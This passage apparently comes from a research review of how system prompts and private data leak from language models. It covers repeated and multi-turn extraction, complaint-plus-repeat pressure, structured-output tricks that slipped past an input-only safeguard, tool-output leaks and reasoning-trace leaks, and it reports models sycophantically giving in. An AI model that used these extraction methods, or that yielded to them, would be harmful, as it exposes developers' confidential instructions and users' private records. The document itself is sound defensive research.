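| Chance per attempt (p) | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 299 |
| 10% | 65.1% | 99.997% | 29 |

If a defence makes leaks ten times rarer, a persistent user has to send about ten times as many messages to get one. That may be enough to protect the prompt if the application limits how many messages each person can send.

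When p varies between cases, the formula can greatly overstate how much repetition raises the chance of a leak. In Dong and colleagues' test of Qwen-2.5-7B, 28.8 percent of all replies leaked. If every pair of prompt and request had leaked at that rate, 99.6 percent of pairs would have leaked at least once in 16 replies. Only 47.2 percent did, because many pairs hardly ever leaked.

Changing the request helps more than repeating it. *Just Ask* tried a plain request on Claude Sonnet 4, and the best result had a similarity of about 0.80 to the true prompt after both three and ten attempts. When the agent chose among different approaches, the similarity rose from 0.76 after three attempts to 0.89 after ten.

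Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, measured how long various defences last against such an attacker. Most of the team works for Swept AI, which sells tools for testing AI systems. Their system prompt held three secret codes. An attacking model sent ten messages per round, for up to 500 rounds, and revised them in light of the replies. Both sides ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. The table shows when a reply first scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for disclosure, where each complete code counts for 0.3:

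| Defence | Rounds until a severe leak |
|---|---|
| Screening of user messages | 39 |
| Secrecy rules in the prompt | 49 |
| Tags marking the user's message as data | 84 |
| A statement that the system prompt has priority | 247 |
| Secrecy rules at the start and end of the prompt | 277 |
| Filter on the model's output | None in 500 |

The order of the first five is weak evidence about which defence is best, because each result comes from a single campaign. If the chance of a breakthrough were constant, two equally good defences would differ by a factor of seven or more, as 39 and 277 do, about a quarter of the time.

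The output filter, alone or combined with the other defences, allowed no leaks in 15,000 attempts. But the filter and the scoring both checked replies for text that overlapped with the system prompt, so a translated or encoded secret would have passed the filter and not been counted as a leak.

Deep and colleagues conclude that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, but one of their tests fits this conclusion poorly. When they combined all the defences except the output filter, only 23 of 5,000 messages caused any leak, and none scored above 0.10, so no reply contained a complete code. However, that combination included some fixed rules for screening messages, so it didn't rely on the model alone.

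They also attacked three models with default safety settings and no added defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed everything within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its highest score, when it revealed all three codes in one reply. Because each model attacked itself, Claude's slower result could mean that it was a better defender or a less effective attacker.

A developer can also look for repeated attempts. Nayan and colleagues built AdvGuard, which checks each message by itself and then links similar messages within a session to find a pattern of probing. In mixed traffic, it detected 91 to 100 percent of attack messages and wrongly flagged at most 3.4 percent of harmless ones. But if only one message in a thousand belonged to an attack, a 3.4 percent rate would mean about 34 false alarms for every real attack message. AdvGuard also can't connect messages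 that a user spreads over several accounts.

### Leakage on the second turn

Each extraction attempt described so far could start in a new conversation. In *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions*, Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the user continues the same conversation. They built a question-answering application whose prompt contained task instructions and two short documents, and ran it on ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama-2-13B.

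The first message contained an ordinary question about news, finance, law or medicine, followed by a request for the hidden text. The second contained a complaint that the model had not complied and repeated the request. A reply counted as a leak if it met Zhang and colleagues' approximate criterion for either the instructions or the documents.

The average leak rate rose from 17.7 percent on the first turn to 86.2 percent on the second. GPT-4's rate rose from 1.6 to 99.9 percent. Gemini 1.0 Pro's rose only from 28.7 to 43.2 percent, partly because it leaked in just 3 percent of medical conversations on the second turn. Google's content filters may have blocked replies in those conversations. Across the seven commercial models, the share of replies that leaked the instructions, whether or not they also leaked the documents, rose from about 10 to 79 percent.

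The true increase in leakage from the first turn to the second may be larger than the measured one. When people checked a sample of replies, they found that 36 percent of the leaks detected on the first turn were false alarms, compared with 4 percent on the second, and that the detector had missed none. These error rates imply that the method overestimates leakage, mostly on the first turn, although Agarwal and colleagues write that it probably underestimates leakage.

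They explain the rise partly by sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in to the user. To test this, they varied both messages in a smaller experiment. These are the average leak rates on the second turn:

| Second message | First message was only a question | First message also asked for the hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint only | 21% | Not tested |
| Repeated request only | Not tested | 47.2% |
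| Complaint and repeated request | 57.5% | 86.5% |

Adding the complaint to a repeated request raised the rate from 47.2 to 86.5 percent. The effect appeared on eight of the ten models, but leakage fell slightly on Claude 2.1 and Gemini. (The printed averages are up to 4 points below the means of the individual models' figures, which doesn't change the comparison.)

Sycophancy and obedience are both plausible explanations. If the first message had asked for the hidden text, the complaint was true, because the model had not followed part of its instructions. The 57.5 percent figure is better evidence of sycophancy, because in that case the user complained about a request that nobody had made.

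The increase may come more from the content of the second message than from its place in the conversation. The first request was attached to a question, and the models often answered the question and ignored the request, while the second message contained nothing else to answer. Sending the second message alone on the first turn would show how much of the increase depends on the earlier turn.

A secrecy instruction reduced second-turn leakage on the commercial models by 50 percentage points, to about 32 percent, but did not help on the open models. When the instruction was combined with six other defences, the rate was 5.3 percent on the commercial models and 59.8 percent on the open ones.

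No later study appears to have repeated this two-turn test on current models. Related work suggests that the effect of pressure now varies by model. *PrivDrift* (2026) tested whether models would reveal secrets that users had mentioned earlier in a conversation. The most forceful requests caused the most leakage on Qwen3-VL-235B but reduced it on GPT-OSS-120B, and DeepSeek-R1 leaked least under moderate pressure. Changing the subject for a few turns before asking made little difference.

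*Loose Lips* (2026) measured leaks of private information in conversations between AI agents. For almost every model, leakage per turn peaked in the first one or two turns and then declined. Longer conversations could still leak more in total. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the overall rate rose from about 1.6 percent with one turn to 4.9 percent with six.

Extra turns also seem to help only when someone is trying to get the model to disclose its prompt. In Fairoze and colleagues' tests, where decoders inferred a secret number from harmless replies, requests spread over several turns revealed almost nothing.

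### Chat template and position

Clearer boundaries in the chat template could help a model distinguish instructions from different sources, but they could also mark exactly which passage to copy. A rule placed after the user's message may have more influence because it is closer to the reply.

Agarwal and colleagues tested several arrangements of this kind. The table gives the change in leak rate, in percentage points, compared with their basic template:

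| Arrangement | Commercial models, first / second turn | Open models, first / second turn |
|---|---|---|
| User's message in a separate turn from the instructions | −5.2 / −7.5 | −4.4 / −7.4 |
| Instructions before and after the user's message | −9.5 / −6.0 | −9.1 / +2.8 |
| XML tags around each part of the prompt | +5.5 / +3.4 | +2.1 / +4.8 |

None of these changes came close to stopping the second request, which succeeded 82 percent of the time on commercial models with the basic template and 93 percent on open ones. The tags slightly increased leakage, perhaps because they made the hidden parts easier to identify. Zhang and colleagues suggest that placing the user's text in the middle of an application's instructions could make extraction harder. They did not test this, and the closest arrangement here, with instructions before and after the user's text, gave mixed results.

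All three arrangements changed the developer's text or the division into turns. None varied only the template's boundary tokens, so the separate effect of those tokens remains unknown.

### Tools and structured output

An application with tools may show more than its final answer, such as the arguments the model sends to a tool, the results that come back, or the documents it retrieved. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, compared leaks through such outputs on five models, using private records and documents instead of system prompts.

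In their tool tests, private content could appear either in the arguments or in a tool result that the application repeated to the user. They first used requests that explicitly sought this content, then removed the explicit cues but kept the task. The table shows how often at least one private item appeared:

| Model | Tool arguments, with / without cues | Repeated tool results, with / without cues |
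|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 28.0% / 2.7% | 36.7% / 6.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 26.7% / 1.3% | 37.3% / 0.7% |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 30.7% / 0% | 40.0% / 0% |
| DeepSeek | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% / 0% | 100% / 2.0% |

Ordinary use of the tools therefore revealed little, but that doesn't protect the application from a user who supplies the cues.

As with longer prompts, retrieving more documents made complete extraction rarer, while partial leaks stayed common. With two documents in the context, MiniMax-M2.5 revealed both in 21 percent of attempts and at least one in 95 percent. With four, it revealed all of them in only about 6 percent of attempts, but at least one every time. The 6 percent is close to the roughly 4 percent (0.21²) we would expect if the model treated the four documents as two independent pairs.

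Asking for a particular output format can elicit information that ordinary questions do not. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes a test by the security company Quarkslab on a client's customer-support assistant. The first 129 attempts asked the assistant about itself in various ways, and all failed. The testers then asked for answers in a structured data format. The assistant disclosed its tool calls, internal procedures for support staff and the output of its safety classifier, but never its system prompt.

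El Yadini attributes this to a safeguard that checked the question but not the answer. The published demonstration is a simplified reconstruction with GPT-4.1 mini, so it shows the mechanism but not how often the requests worked on the client's system. The case also shows that a developer can keep the system prompt secret and still expose much of how the application works.

Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite effect when the developer chose the format. Requiring answers in a fixed JSON structure lowered leakage by 13 points on the first turn and 14 on the second for commercial models, and by 12 and 28 points for open models. A fixed structure gives the model few places to put hidden text, whereas a user who chooses the format can include fields for the material the developer wanted to hide.

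### Reasoning mode

Many current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This reasoning may take a secrecy instruction into account, but it may also copy the protected text. Whether the copy becomes a leak depends on whether the application shows the reasoning to users, stores it in logs or discards it.

*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off. The system prompts were for invented organisations, such as a hospital and a tax office. Each contained three people's records and a rule that users could see only their own. The models were asked directly for another person's data, or were asked to correct a false entry or to translate or summarise the records.

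Turning on reasoning lowered the share of Qwen3 8B's answers that leaked protected data from 55 to 42 percent, but the rate was 65 percent when leaks in the reasoning were also counted. For Apertus 8B, leaks in answers rose from 69 to 79 percent, and the combined rate was 87 percent. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely leaked records in its answers, but it exposed them in half of its replies when the reasoning was included. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference.

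Hiding the reasoning would not remove every leak, because a model can still use it to work out facts about a record and give them in its answer. Otroshi Shahreza asked models for such facts, including age differences and whether someone had a mental-health diagnosis. Each question had two versions with different correct answers, to rule out lucky guesses. Qwen3 8B got both right in 19 percent of pairs without reasoning and 75 percent with it, while Gemma 4 12B almost never got both right, with or without reasoning.

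Even a refusal could partly reveal the information it was meant to protect, as the missing numbers did in Fairoze and colleagues' tests. With reasoning on, Qwen3 32B refused to answer the mental-health question for 75 percent of people who had a psychiatric diagnosis and 25 percent of those who did not. If half the people in the records had a diagnosis, a refusal would raise the probability that a given person had one from 50 to 75 percent.

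Other studies of private data also find that reasoning has mixed effects. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) found that leakage rose significantly on every model except OpenAI's o3 once the reasoning limit reached 138 tokens. On o3, leakage rose gradually to 53 percent at 1,035 tokens, apparently because shorter limits often cut off the reply. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tested whether agents combined harmless-looking pieces of information into a sensitive conclusion. Reasoning lowered the leak rate in final answers by 8 percentage points, but the rate remained around 80 percent.

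Private text can also move from the reasoning into an answer. *Leaky Thoughts* (2025) examined 100 leaks in answers and attributed 9.4 percent of the cases to reasoning that spilled into the reply. This can also happen a turn later. Otroshi Shahreza removed the other person's record from the prompt after the first reply but left the earlier reasoning in the conversation. When the user asked what the model had found, Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 conversations, though most of the other models almost never did.

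These experiments mostly measure the disclosure of personal data. None compares how often a model recites the developer's instructions when reasoning is on and when it is off.
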